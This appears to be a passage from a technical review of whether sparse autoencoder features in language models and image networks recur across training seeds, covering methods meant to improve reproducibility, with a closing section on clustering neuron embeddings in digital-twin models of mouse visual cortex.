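Another language model wrote the descriptions in the table by reading texts where each feature was active and summarizing what they had in common. Unstable features mostly respond to a word's spelling, for instance to words that start with "Tor". Stable features more often respond to a word's meaning or its role in the sentence, as with reflexive pronouns or the phrase "so as to". Given only the descriptions of 100 features, GPT-5 classified the features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

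Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features had counterparts in all eight other SAEs and the rarest had none. In between, many features without a counterpart were active more often than those that had one in all eight, so frequency alone does not cleanly separate the two groups.

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much stable and unstable features each contribute. They set the coefficients of randomly chosen features to zero and measured the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. They also put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Because unstable features are active less often, the group zeroed four times as many of them as stable features.

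With N = 100, masking removes an average of 100 × 0.0044 = 0.44 active stable features per token, or 400 × 0.0018 = 0.72 active unstable ones. Masking the unstable features barely changed the explained variance and raised the prediction loss only modestly, while masking the stable features worsened both much more. Rarity cannot explain this difference, because the masked unstable features were active more often in total, so an average activation of an unstable feature must also contribute less than one of a stable feature.

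### One subspace, different axes

When a feature from the first SAE has no match in the second, the second SAE may not represent that part of the activations, or it may represent it with different directions. Suppose the first SAE has three features in a plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and the second has three in the same plane, at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each set can express every vector in the plane as a sum with positive coefficients. But each feature is 60° from the nearest feature in the other set, a cosine of 0.5, so none of them counts as a match.

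Gerasimov and colleagues propose that much of the instability arises in this way. They first measured how many dimensions each class of features occupies, using the effective rank. If σ₁, σ₂, ... are the singular values of the matrix of decoder directions, and pᵢ is σᵢ divided by their sum, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 3 and 1 give 1.75, because the second dimension contributes less. In sets of equal size, unstable features had an effective rank of 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, depending on the cutoff, and stable features had one of 80 to 81%.

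The group then checked whether this region recurs, in three steps.

1. Take the unstable features of one SAE and find the r directions that capture most of their squared length.
2. Project the unstable features of another SAE onto those r directions.
3. Compare the share of squared length that remains with the share that the second SAE's own best r directions would capture.

The two shares were close, so the first SAE's subspace described the second SAE's unstable features nearly as well as their own did.

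However, this subspace is large. An effective rank of 59 to 65% corresponds to about 450 to 500 dimensions, and even a random 450-dimensional subspace captures 59% of a random vector's squared length on average. In a second, more convincing test, the group trained a classifier to recognize unstable features from their decoder directions alone, and it worked almost as well on a different SAE as on the one it was trained on. This would not happen if the directions were random, so the unstable features of different seeds do tend to lie in a common region.

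*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used SVCCA, a similarity score unaffected by rotations, to compare two SAEs trained on the same one-layer language model. The score was 0.92 out of 1, even though SAEs with different seeds do not find the same individual features.

### A synthetic dictionary

To test whether a shared subspace is enough to make features unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. They trained TopK SAEs on these activations with several seeds. The 80 unrelated features reappeared across seeds nearly every time and closely matched the true directions. The 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of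 the time and matched the true directions less well.

Some information about the true features remained. The group took activations with exactly one active unstable feature and subtracted the contributions of the other features. The remainders formed clusters whose centers were closer to the true directions than the SAE's own features were. This method is only a diagnostic because it requires knowing the number of true features.

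The 25% is lower than random axes within the plane would give. Directions with a cosine of at least 0.7 to a given direction cover 91° of the full 360°, so a single random direction in the plane would match it 25% of the time, and at least one of 20 random directions would match it more than 99% of the time. Most of the features that the SAEs learned for this group must therefore bunch together within the plane or point partly out of it. The model shows that features in a shared subspace can fail to return, but choosing different axes within that subspace is probably not the whole reason. The researchers also caution that the model does not prove that every unstable feature in a real network arises this way.

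### An SAE on an untrained network

The group repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, where recurring features would still appear if SAE training alone produced them. The share of stable features fell sharply, and most features were unstable over a wide range of cosine thresholds. Most of the stability on the trained GPT-2 therefore depends on structure the language model learned in training.

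The automatic descriptions did not reliably distinguish features of the trained network from features of the untrained one, because both could receive high scores. A description scores high if a language model can use it to predict which texts activate the feature, and a feature can respond to a recognizable set of words even in a random network. A high-scoring description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the network learned.

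### When the language model is retrained too

All of these experiments kept the language model fixed and varied only the SAE, which is like refitting a probe on a frozen network. A feature that appears in all 95 SAEs could still be absent if someone trained GPT-2 again.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives a reason to expect this for some features. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of one of a network's blocks from its input. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, most of the features shared by transcoders with different seeds corresponded to single neurons of the network. A dictionary of a million features contained only about 22,000 stable ones, close to the block's 20,480 neuron features. Transcoders with different seeds can recover the same neurons because they are trained on the same network, but a retrained network would have its neurons in a different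 order and perhaps with different roles.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, varied the language model's own seed, using nine training runs of Pythia-70m. An SAE trained on one run usually reconstructed another run's activations poorly. Its average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, where a negative value means the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the mean. After a Procrustes rotation aligned the two runs' activations, the same SAE explained 0.85 to 0.99 of the variance. McCann concludes that the runs have the same features in rotated coordinates, much as Li and Ni found for the coordinates of image classifiers.

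Reconstruction is a weak test of that claim, though. In a smaller network that McCann also studied, SAEs reconstructed random noise that had the same mean and covariance as the activations, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. An SAE can thus accurately reconstruct data that contain none of the features it learned.

Checking whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both runs is more informative. On Pythia, the average correlation of a feature's activity between runs was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. After the rotation, 15 to 51% of features, depending on the layer, had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation therefore recovers part of the agreement, but most of the variation in a typical feature's activity is still not shared between runs.

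The SAEs were also trained on only about 65,000 tokens, compared with a billion in the GPT-2 experiments. In addition, one result is hard to reconcile with the others. Before any rotation, the cosine between an SAE's decoder direction and its closest match in an SAE from a different run averaged 0.91 to 0.93. If the runs differ by a random rotation, as McCann argues, these directions should be unrelated before rotation, and the closest match among several thousand should have a cosine below 0.2.

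One possible explanation is that all the SAEs started from the same initial weights and changed little during such short training. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which probably helped other researchers find matching features in neighboring layers. A convincing test would use well-trained SAEs, each with its own seed, on several runs of the same language model.

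### How much the unstable features matter

The masking results suggest that researchers who want to know what drives GPT-2's reconstruction or predictions on average can mostly ignore unstable features. Ignoring them is less reasonable for someone looking for a particular rare concept. One SAE trained by Paulo and Belrose had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The feature's description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy, yet its cosine similarity with its counterpart in a second SAE was only 0.10. A researcher who had only the second SAE could easily have concluded that the network did not represent this pattern.

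In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that unstable features can still be important, because many concepts need more than one direction to represent them. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, and moving an activation along the circle from Wednesday to Thursday gradually changes the words the model predicts. An SAE can cover this circle with a few features that together span its plane, or with many features that each respond to a small part of the circle. There are several equally valid ways to do either, so different seeds can produce different features for the same circle. On this view, researchers should look for groups of features instead of interpreting each one separately.

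The two positions are compatible because single features can have little effect even when the region they share represents something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this when they built an SAE from recurring features and trained it briefly. Some of its features moved toward less reproducible directions, presumably because that improved the reconstruction.

It is still uncertain how much of a network's important content lies in features that change between seeds. The masking experiment covers only the most extreme of these features. Based on the shares and frequencies in the table, about 38 of the 64 features active on an average GPT-2 token are stable and only 3 are unstable. The other 23 or so are in between, and the experiment did not mask them. If important concepts with several valid sets of axes are common, many of their features could be in this middle group.

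### Removing a feature and its match

Two features that match may not do the same thing, because cosine similarity doesn't measure when each is active. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. Li removed one feature's contribution at one layer, ran the later layers and recorded the change in the output, then did the same with the matching feature from another SAE. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

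| Network and layer | Pairs tested | Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 2,560 | 512 | 304 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 2,560 | 1,338 | 1,057 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 2,560 | 2,016 | 1,790 |

No pair with either cosine at or below 0.7 passed, but 11 to 41% of the pairs above the threshold failed as well. Li shows why with a formula for the difference between two features' contributions at the layer where they are removed:

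error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ measures how well the two features' activity agrees across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. A pair's error must be at most 0.25. If the strengths are equal and c is 0.95, the error is 0.20 when ρ is 0.95 but 0.67 when ρ is 0.7. Even with identical activity and strength, c must be at least 0.875, so the usual threshold of 0.7 is too loose for this purpose.

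Li also tried to replace a feature with a weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE. This worked for at most 11 of the pairs that fell short of 0.7 on either cosine in any setting. The failure doesn't rule out a shared subspace, because the combination could rescale the second SAE's features but not change their directions or when they are active. But it means that two SAEs can describe the same activations about equally well without giving researchers the same features to remove.

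## Training sparse autoencoders so that features recur

Different dictionaries of features can have almost the same ordinary SAE loss, so several groups have tried to narrow the choice by changing the loss, the directions the decoder may use, the training texts or the starting weights.

The simplest change is to use another standard type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. The cutoffs for stable and unstable features are the same as before.

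| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active features, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. The ReLU SAE has almost no unstable features, but it explains 83.3% of the variance, compared with 89.2% for the TopK SAE at about the same sparsity. JumpReLU reduces instability while giving up less explained variance than ReLU. With 93 active features, it explains 90.2% of the variance, and 3.8% of its features are unstable. A TopK SAE explains the same share with 80 active features, but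 11.8% of its features are unstable.

The group also changed how the loss measures the reconstruction error r = ĥ − h, using

rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r,

where Σ is the covariance of the activations and λ is a small constant. With α = 0 this is the ordinary squared error. With α = 1, an error of a given size costs more along directions in which the activations vary little. Unstable features contribute little to the ordinary reconstruction, so giving their directions more weight might determine them better. Raising α did reduce the unstable share, but it also made the explained variance much worse.

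### A penalty on the weights

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, the researchers add the squared size of the SAE's own weights to the loss:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²).

This is an L2 penalty. They also tried an L1 penalty, which uses absolute values instead of squares. In the main experiments every decoder direction has length 1, so the last term is constant and the penalty affects only the encoder.

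When several encoders give the same coefficient, the penalty is lowest for the one whose weights have the smallest squared length. For the activation (3, 4), the encoder weights (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 2) both give a coefficient of 5, but their squared lengths are 1 and 5. The weights with the smallest squared length always point along the activation. The penalty applies at every training step, but a rare feature improves the reconstruction only on the few tokens where it is active, so its weights can shrink to zero.

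The researchers first trained SAEs with 1,568 features on the pixels of handwritten digits, using three seeds. With the L2 penalty, the share of features that passed a strict match on both encoder and decoder directions rose from 1.7% to 12.5% (from about 27 features to 197). With the L1 penalty, it rose to 14.1% and almost all the features stayed in use, so on this simple data a penalty can increase recurrence without shrinking the dictionary.

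The researchers used the L2 penalty for language models. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, again with three seeds, and allowed between 40 and 320 active features per token. They counted a feature as live if the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder directions was above 0.1.

| Live features, Pythia-70M | No penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean best cosine | at most 0.32 | about 0.7 |
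| Decoder cosine above 0.7 | under 10% | about 50% |
| Strict match on encoder and decoder | under 2% | about 35% |

These percentages are of very different numbers of features. With 40 active features per token, all 16,384 features stayed live without the penalty, but only 1,699 did with it. The number of strictly shared features therefore rose only from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699). The number with a close decoder match probably fell, from as many as 1,600 to about 850.

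Features in smaller dictionaries usually recur better even without a penalty, so the obvious control is an SAE with only 1,700 features from the start. The researchers did not train one, but they suspect it would learn largely similar features. If so, the penalty is mainly an automatic way to choose the dictionary's size, which can still be useful because engineers otherwise have to try many sizes.

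The baseline in this comparison is also unusually low. The SAEs trained without the penalty had a cosine of 0.32, not far above the roughly 0.18 expected for the best match among 16,384 random directions in Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of features passed a similar strict test on the larger Pythia-160M. It is unclear whether the penalty would help as much in SAEs whose features already recur that often.

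To test whether the features are useful, the researchers steered the model by adding five times a feature's decoder direction to the activations while the model wrote a text. They drew 300 live features from each SAE, asked a language model to describe each one, and steered with every described feature on three prompts. GPT-5.1 judged that steering had moved the text toward the description in 57 of 900 texts (6.3%) for SAEs trained without the penalty and 72 of 555 (13.0%) for SAEs trained with it.

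The second total is smaller because 115 of the 300 features from the penalized SAE received no valid description. If those features count as failures, the rate is 72 of 900, or 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could easily be due to chance. The penalty doubled the success rate only among features that a language model could describe. Among those, the rank correlation between description quality and steering success was also somewhat higher, at 0.14 instead of 0.06.

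### Directions built from data points

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict the decoder instead of penalizing it. Each feature's direction must be a weighted average of real activations:

D = WA.

Here A has one activation per row, D has one feature direction per row, and the weights in each row of W are at least zero and add up to 1. If the only two activations are (4, 0) and (0, 4), equal weights give the direction (2, 2), but no weights give (1, −1). The set of all these weighted averages of the activations is the *convex hull* of the data.

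Their image networks produce over 60 million activations per pass through the training photos, so W would be far too large. The group therefore replaces A with a matrix C of 32,000 cluster centers, found with the K-means algorithm. The centers leave out the most extreme activations, so a relaxed version allows each direction to move a small distance away from the averages:

D = WC + Λ, where each row of Λ has a length of at most δ.

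Training adjusts W and Λ but leaves C fixed. The SAEs had 2,000 features and were trained on DINOv2. Stability was measured over four runs as the average cosine similarity between features after one-to-one matching.

| Method, DINOv2 | Explained variance | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.895 | 0.54 |
| ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | 0.839 | 0.71 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.893 | 0.93 |
| Convex matrix factorization | 0.555 | 0.93 |

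The archetypal SAE is as stable as convex matrix factorization, an older method that also builds its directions from data points. It also reconstructs the activations almost as well as the TopK SAE, so on these figures it avoids the trade-off seen on GPT-2.

It is less clear that the constraint itself produces the agreement. Fel and colleagues standardize the activations, which normally makes their average zero. The zero vector is then a weighted average of the cluster centers, with every weight positive, so the convex hull of the centers contains short vectors in every direction that the centers span. An SAE can make up for a short vector with a larger coefficient, so the constraint rules out hardly any directions and only makes some of them harder to use.

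Fel and colleagues also prove a limit on how far two archetypal dictionaries with k features can differ. For identical data it is

‖D − D′‖ ≤ 2√k × ‖A‖.

But any two dictionaries of k unit-length directions differ by at most 2√k, so even dictionaries with nothing in common satisfy this limit whenever ‖A‖ is at least 1, as it is for any realistic dataset.

The starting point may explain part of the agreement. In the published code, W begins as an identity matrix, so the initial dictionary consists of the first 2,000 cluster centers. If every run uses the same centers, they all start from the same dictionary. The paper does not say whether each seed used newly computed centers. Training ordinary TopK SAEs from the same initial directions would show how much the starting point contributes.

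The score expected by chance is also higher for these dictionaries. A single axis accounts for about 17% of the squared length of the archetypal directions, compared with 0.7% for the TopK SAE, so two unrelated archetypal directions tend to be more alike than two unrelated TopK directions. Random averages of the same cluster centers would be a fair baseline.

Archetypal SAEs may not carry over easily to language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried them on text activations and could not get competitive reconstruction.

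### Features in a fixed order

The loss of an ordinary SAE stays the same if two features swap places. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, remove this freedom by training the first feature to reconstruct the activation as well as it can alone, then the first two together, and so on. The loss is

Σ p(ℓ) × ‖h − W_dec z⁽ˡ⁾‖²,

where z⁽ˡ⁾ keeps the coefficients of the first ℓ features and sets the others to zero, and p(ℓ) is the weight given to that length. An earlier design, the Matryoshka SAE, does this for only a few values of ℓ, so features within the same group can still swap places.

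A fixed order would let researchers compare feature 17 of one SAE directly with feature 17 of another. But the usual matching algorithm ignores feature order, so match scores can rise only if the new loss also changes which directions the SAE learns.

Wang and colleagues give a theorem for an idealized case in which every activation is a sum of at most m true features with positive coefficients, and any 2m of the true feature directions are linearly independent. Each activation then has only one such decomposition, because subtracting one decomposition from a different one would give a nontrivial combination of at most 2m directions that equals zero, contradicting their linear independence. The theorem states that, in this case, the ordered loss has a single best solution, with the true features arranged from most to least frequent.

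The theorem needs at least one more condition, because the loss ranks features by how much squared error they remove. Suppose feature A is active on two of three inputs with a coefficient of 1, feature B is active on the third with a coefficient of 3, and their directions are perpendicular. Keeping only A leaves a squared error of 9, while keeping only B leaves 2. The best ordered SAE therefore puts B first, even though A is active more often.

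The independence condition also excludes the case that Gerasimov and colleagues consider typical of unstable features, in which several true features share a plane. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the condition then holds only for m = 1, whereas m was 8 in their synthetic data.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 100 known features in 80 dimensions, of which five were active in each example. All features had the same distribution of coefficients, so ranking them by frequency or by squared error gave the same order.

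| Artificial data, ten seeds | Average cosine between seeds | Average cosine with true features | Rank correlation with true order |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Matryoshka SAE, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Ordered SAE | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The ordered SAE also had the lowest reconstruction error, which surprised the group because its loss is more restrictive. In a second experiment, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, the ordered SAE recovered the true features only about as well as the TopK SAE, with an average cosine near 0.9 when the features were about equally frequent, and its reconstruction error was higher. The large gain in the first experiment may therefore depend on the data or the training settings.

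Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 features on Gemma-2 2B, using nine seeds. The rank correlation between the feature orders of two seeds reached almost 0.8 for the ordered SAE, compared with about 0.5 for the Matryoshka SAE with fixed groups. The ordered SAE's first thousand or so features also matched better between seeds than those of a Matryoshka SAE with random group sizes, but it was less stable than both Matryoshka designs over the whole dictionary. On Pythia-70M, its advantage over random groups ended after about 128 features, and the version with fixed groups was more stable. Wang and colleagues did not measure the stability of an ordinary TopK SAE on either model, so these results don't show whether ordering improves on the standard method.

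The loss explains the decline toward the end of the dictionary. The first feature appears in every term of the sum but the last appears only in the final term, so later features receive little training. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, two ordered SAEs started from the same weights but trained on different text collections. Their average cosine over the whole dictionary was 0.8 because the later features had hardly moved from their starting values. High agreement between SAEs that share starting weights can therefore be weak evidence about the network.

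The ordered SAEs reconstructed the activations slightly less well and took more computation to train. Wang and colleagues also inserted single features from an SAE with 65,536 features into one with 4,096 and checked whether the reconstruction improved. It improved for 73.8% of the features with an ordinary type of SAE and for 33.8% with the ordered type, which they take as a sign that the small ordered SAE misses less. However, if many of the larger ordered SAE's later features are poorly trained, inserting them would not improve the reconstruction, whatever the small SAE misses.

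### Target frequencies and model-generated text

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, control how often each feature is active. Their method divides the features into groups with different target frequencies. During training, it adjusts each feature's bias, a number that the encoder adds when computing the feature's coefficient. If a feature with a target of 1% is active on 3% of tokens, the method lowers its bias so that it is active less often.

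A target frequency could rule out some alternative dictionaries, such as one that splits a common feature into several rare ones. The group proves that training with a simplified version of the method recovers all the true features when the activations are sparse sums of them and certain other conditions hold. This is a stronger type of result than the theorem for ordered SAEs, because it covers what the training algorithm finds as well as which solution is best. The group also reports that the method gives more consistent features than TopK on language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. It reports that SAEs with an L1 penalty are consistent too, but have a worse balance between sparsity and reconstruction, which agrees with the GPT-2 comparison.

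In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) changed only the SAE's training texts. They suspected that features vary between seeds partly because the texts contain material that the language model never learned to handle, so they had the model generate the texts itself from only a start-of-document marker. They trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds on each collection of texts, and counted the features whose matched decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

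| Language model | Model's own texts | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 71.5% | 61.1–71.4% (instructions) |
| Pythia 2.8B | 29.1% | 12.8–22.3% (instructions) |
| GPT-2 | 52.6% | 52.1–54.1% (web text) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2–22.5% (web text) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 9.4–10.7% (web text) |

Training SAEs on the model's own texts gave more shared features than training them on collections of instructions and answers, though two of the three differences were negligible on the smaller Pythia model. It mostly gave fewer shared features than training on ordinary web text, which resembles the models' training data. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds, so the small differences may be noise. Cho and colleagues also found that classifiers using the SAE's output were most accurate with the model's own texts in 12 of 18 comparisons, even though fewer features recurred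 than with web text.

### Starting from features that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues leave the loss alone and combine the results of several ordinary training runs.

1. Train several TopK SAEs with different seeds.
2. Go through their features one by one. Add a feature to a common pool only if its cosine with every feature already there is below 0.7.
3. For each feature in the pool, calculate the share of the original SAEs that contain a match.
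4. Start a new SAE with the 16,384 features that recur most often.
5. Train it briefly, on about two million tokens. The original SAEs trained on a billion.

Only about 8,500 features of a single SAE on GPT-2 are stable, too few to fill the new dictionary. The pool also contains features that appear in only some of the runs, and these fill the remaining places. In one example, every selected feature had a recurrence of at least about 0.3.

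After the brief training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE given the same extra training. The most recurrent features were a much better starting point than the least recurrent features in the pool. An SAE built from the least recurrent features did worse than one trained from random weights on the same two million tokens.

Downstream results changed little. The average score of the automatic descriptions rose from 0.818 to 0.850, and the accuracy of single-feature classifiers rose from 0.656 to 0.673. Two scores for removing chosen information from the network fell, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

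The procedure selects features because they recur, so recurrence is guaranteed to be high at the start, and the brief training gives the features little time to change. Some still drifted toward less reproducible directions, and it is unclear how far they would drift with longer training.

The measure of success is also based on matches with ordinary SAEs, but a researcher who wants a reproducible dictionary would need to know whether two pooled SAEs, built from separate sets of seeds, match each other. They would probably agree on the most stable features, but which features with a recurrence near 0.3 they include could depend heavily on the seeds in each pool. The method also requires several full training runs, although a modest number was enough to reduce the share of unstable features considerably.

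### Agreement on an arbitrary basis

A training method can make runs agree on features without bringing those features closer to what the network represents. In the earlier example, two sets of three axes describe the same plane equally well. If the loss slightly favored an axis found in only one set, every run would learn that set, even if nothing in the network distinguished the two.

Researchers can detect when SAEs agree on wrong features by training them on artificial data whose true features are known. In the first experiment by Wang and colleagues, the TopK SAEs agreed more with each other (0.57) than with the true features (0.48), so part of their agreement was on wrong directions. The ordered SAEs matched the true features much more closely. However, the data met the ordered method's assumptions, so data in which several true features share a plane would be a harder test.

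Fel and colleagues ran a comparable test with real image networks. They made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and trained SAEs with as many features as the set had objects. They checked how accurately the best single feature indicated whether an object was present. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 0.81 for the TopK SAE and 0.94 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. With 20 objects, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so the TopK result is weak and the gain is substantial. However, the test used SAEs with the right number of features, which researchers rarely know in advance.

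In a second test, the known directions were the output weights for each class of an image classifier. For each class, the group found the SAE feature with the most similar direction. With 32,000 features on the classifier ConvNeXt, the average similarity was 0.17 for the TopK SAE and 0.56 for the relaxed archetypal SAE with δ = 1. With 512 features, the archetypal SAE scored lower than the TopK SAE, 0.12 against 0.17. The classifier uses these directions to make its decisions, so the result for large dictionaries is good evidence that the archetypal features are not arbitrary, but the test covers only the directions that separate the classes.

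Removing a feature (ablation) tests whether it affects the network's output. Researchers could repeat Li's comparison of matched features from two seeds on constrained SAEs. If removing matched features had similar effects, that would show that the runs agree on more than the direction. It would not show which axes are the right ones, because removing an axis from either set in the plane example would change the output. The related steering experiment with the weight penalty measured success within each SAE and did not compare matched features across seeds.

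A third check is to train the SAEs on a network that has not itself been trained. Ordinary TopK SAEs passed this check because their features recurred much less on a GPT-2 with random weights than on the trained model. The studies of the weight penalty, archetypal SAEs and ordered SAEs do not report it. The check would be most informative for archetypal SAEs, because cluster centers shared between runs could make the features agree even on a network that has learned nothing.

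## Neuron embeddings in models of visual cortex

Neuroscientists have established that the cells of the retina fall into distinct types, but they still dispute whether the excitatory neurons (those that activate other neurons) in the mouse's visual cortex do too. Several groups have looked for types with neural networks that predict how each neuron responds to images. Such a network learns a vector of weights for every neuron, and the researchers cluster these vectors. The derived measurement is the cluster to which a neuron belongs, which researchers would like to treat as a fact about a living cell, so it should not depend on the network's random seed.

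### A shared core and one readout per neuron

The main studies use recordings from the 2022 Sensorium competition. Seven mice looked at grayscale photos while a microscope recorded the activity of 54,569 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process images. The data also include each mouse's running speed and the size and position of its pupils, which affect the neurons' responses.

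A network for such data has two parts. All neurons share the *core*, a convolutional network that turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, with one vector of K numbers for each position. Each neuron has its own *readout*, which takes the feature vector φ at the position the neuron responds to and multiplies it by the neuron's weights z:

r̂ = zᵀφ.

If φ is (2, 0, 1) and z is (1, 3, 2), the predicted response is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. Most versions then apply a final nonlinear function. Training adjusts the core and all the readouts together to minimize the Poisson loss, which is the average of r̂ − r log r̂, where r̂ is the predicted response and r is the measured response. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the measurement. For example, if r is 3, the loss is −0.30 for a prediction of 3 and 0.17 for a prediction of 5.

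There are two common ways to choose the position. The older *factorized readout* learns a mask, with one weight for each position on the grid, and combines it with the neuron's feature weights. The newer *Gaussian readout* learns a single position. It samples the position from a bell curve during training and uses the curve's center afterwards.

Neuroscientists call such networks digital twins because researchers can run experiments on them that would take too long in an animal. The weight vector z describes what the neuron computes from its part of the image, so it can serve as the neuron's *embedding*. Two neurons with the same z compute the same function even if they respond to different parts of the image. If neurons fall into functional types, their embeddings should form clusters.

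### Many embeddings for one function

A core usually computes more features than necessary. Suppose two of its channels always have the same value f. A neuron whose response is 2f can have the weights (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) or (3, −1) on these channels, and all four give the same predictions.

This can cause a clustering algorithm to group neurons incorrectly, even within one training run. If one neuron has the embedding (2, 0) and a second neuron with the same function has (0, 2), their embeddings are 2.8 apart. A third neuron with (1.5, 0), which responds less strongly than both, is only 0.5 from the first.

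Rotating or reordering the core's channels doesn't affect the clustering, which depends only on the distances between embeddings. But rescaling a channel would change those distances and the size of any penalty on the weights, even if the predictions stayed the same. In *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex*, Turishcheva, Burg and colleagues (2024) therefore standardize each of the core's output features and don't let training rescale them.

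### The adjusted Rand index

The group measures agreement between two clusterings with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts pairs of neurons. Let N be the number of all pairs, A the number that the first run puts in the same cluster, B the number that the second run does, and S the number that both do. Random clusterings with the same cluster sizes would share AB/N pairs on average. Then

ARI = (S − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N).

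Suppose one run sorts six neurons into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another sorts them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Of the 15 possible pairs, the first run groups 6 together, the second groups 7 together, and 4 pairs are together in both. Chance would give 6 × 7/15 = 2.8 shared pairs, and the mean of 6 and 7 is 6.5, so the ARI is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. The score is this low even though only neuron 3 moved, because that neuron belongs to a third of all pairs.

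The ARI is 1 for identical clusterings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and sometimes negative. Renaming the clusters does not change it, so researchers can compare runs without first aligning their embeddings. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* instead measures consistency by fitting a linear regression from one run's embeddings to another's.

### Sparse embeddings that still disagree

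Turishcheva and colleagues trained every version of their model three times with different initial weights. They clustered the embeddings with k-means, which assigns each neuron to the nearest of k centers, and tried values of k from 5 to 100 because the number of neuron types is unknown.

Their core learns 16 features and computes each at eight orientations, 45 degrees apart, so each neuron's embedding has 128 numbers. Two neurons that differ only in preferring vertical or horizontal edges have the same eight numbers for each feature, shifted by two places. Before clustering, the group shifts each neuron's numbers to bring the embeddings as close together as possible, so that neurons of the same type aren't separated by their preferred orientation.

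The Gaussian readout without a penalty predicted the responses substantially better than the factorized readout. Part of this advantage may come from correcting for eye movements, which only the Gaussian readout can do. But its clusters agreed less between seeds, regardless of the number of clusters.

Turishcheva and colleagues suspected that the difference came from regularization. The factorized readout needs a strong L1 penalty to find a neuron's position, and modelers had dropped this penalty when they switched to the Gaussian readout. The group therefore put an L1 penalty of strength γ back on the neurons' feature weights. With γ at 50 or 100, most weights went to zero, and the neurons formed more distinct groups in two-dimensional maps of the embeddings. Prediction became about as poor as with the factorized readout, and the clusters agreed no better between seeds. The group concludes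 that a strong penalty creates structure by forcing weights to zero, but not the same structure in every run.

One reason may be that an L1 penalty does not favor any of the solutions (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) in the example with two identical channels, because the absolute weights in each add up to 2. The penalty only rules out solutions such as (3, −1), whose absolute weights add up to 4.

### A separate penalty strength for each neuron

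The factorized readout penalizes the mask and the feature weights together, so the strength of the penalty on a neuron's feature weights depends on its mask. The Gaussian readout has no mask, and γ is the same for every neuron.

The group's *adaptive regularization* gives each neuron its own penalty strength, which training adjusts along with the weights. A second term keeps these strengths near 1, because training could otherwise remove the penalty by setting them all to zero. The resulting clusters agreed better between seeds than those of the factorized readout or of the Gaussian readout with a uniform penalty, and the predictions stayed close to those of the best Gaussian model. The researchers still describe the agreement as not very high in absolute terms.

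### Removing redundant channels

Pruning deals with redundant channels more directly. Removing one of two identical channels from the core leaves only one embedding for each function in the example, a weight of 2 on the remaining channel.

1. Train the model as usual.
2. Switch off one output channel of the core at a time, and measure how much the predictions worsen.
3. Remove the channel whose loss does the least damage.
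4. Train the smaller model a little further.
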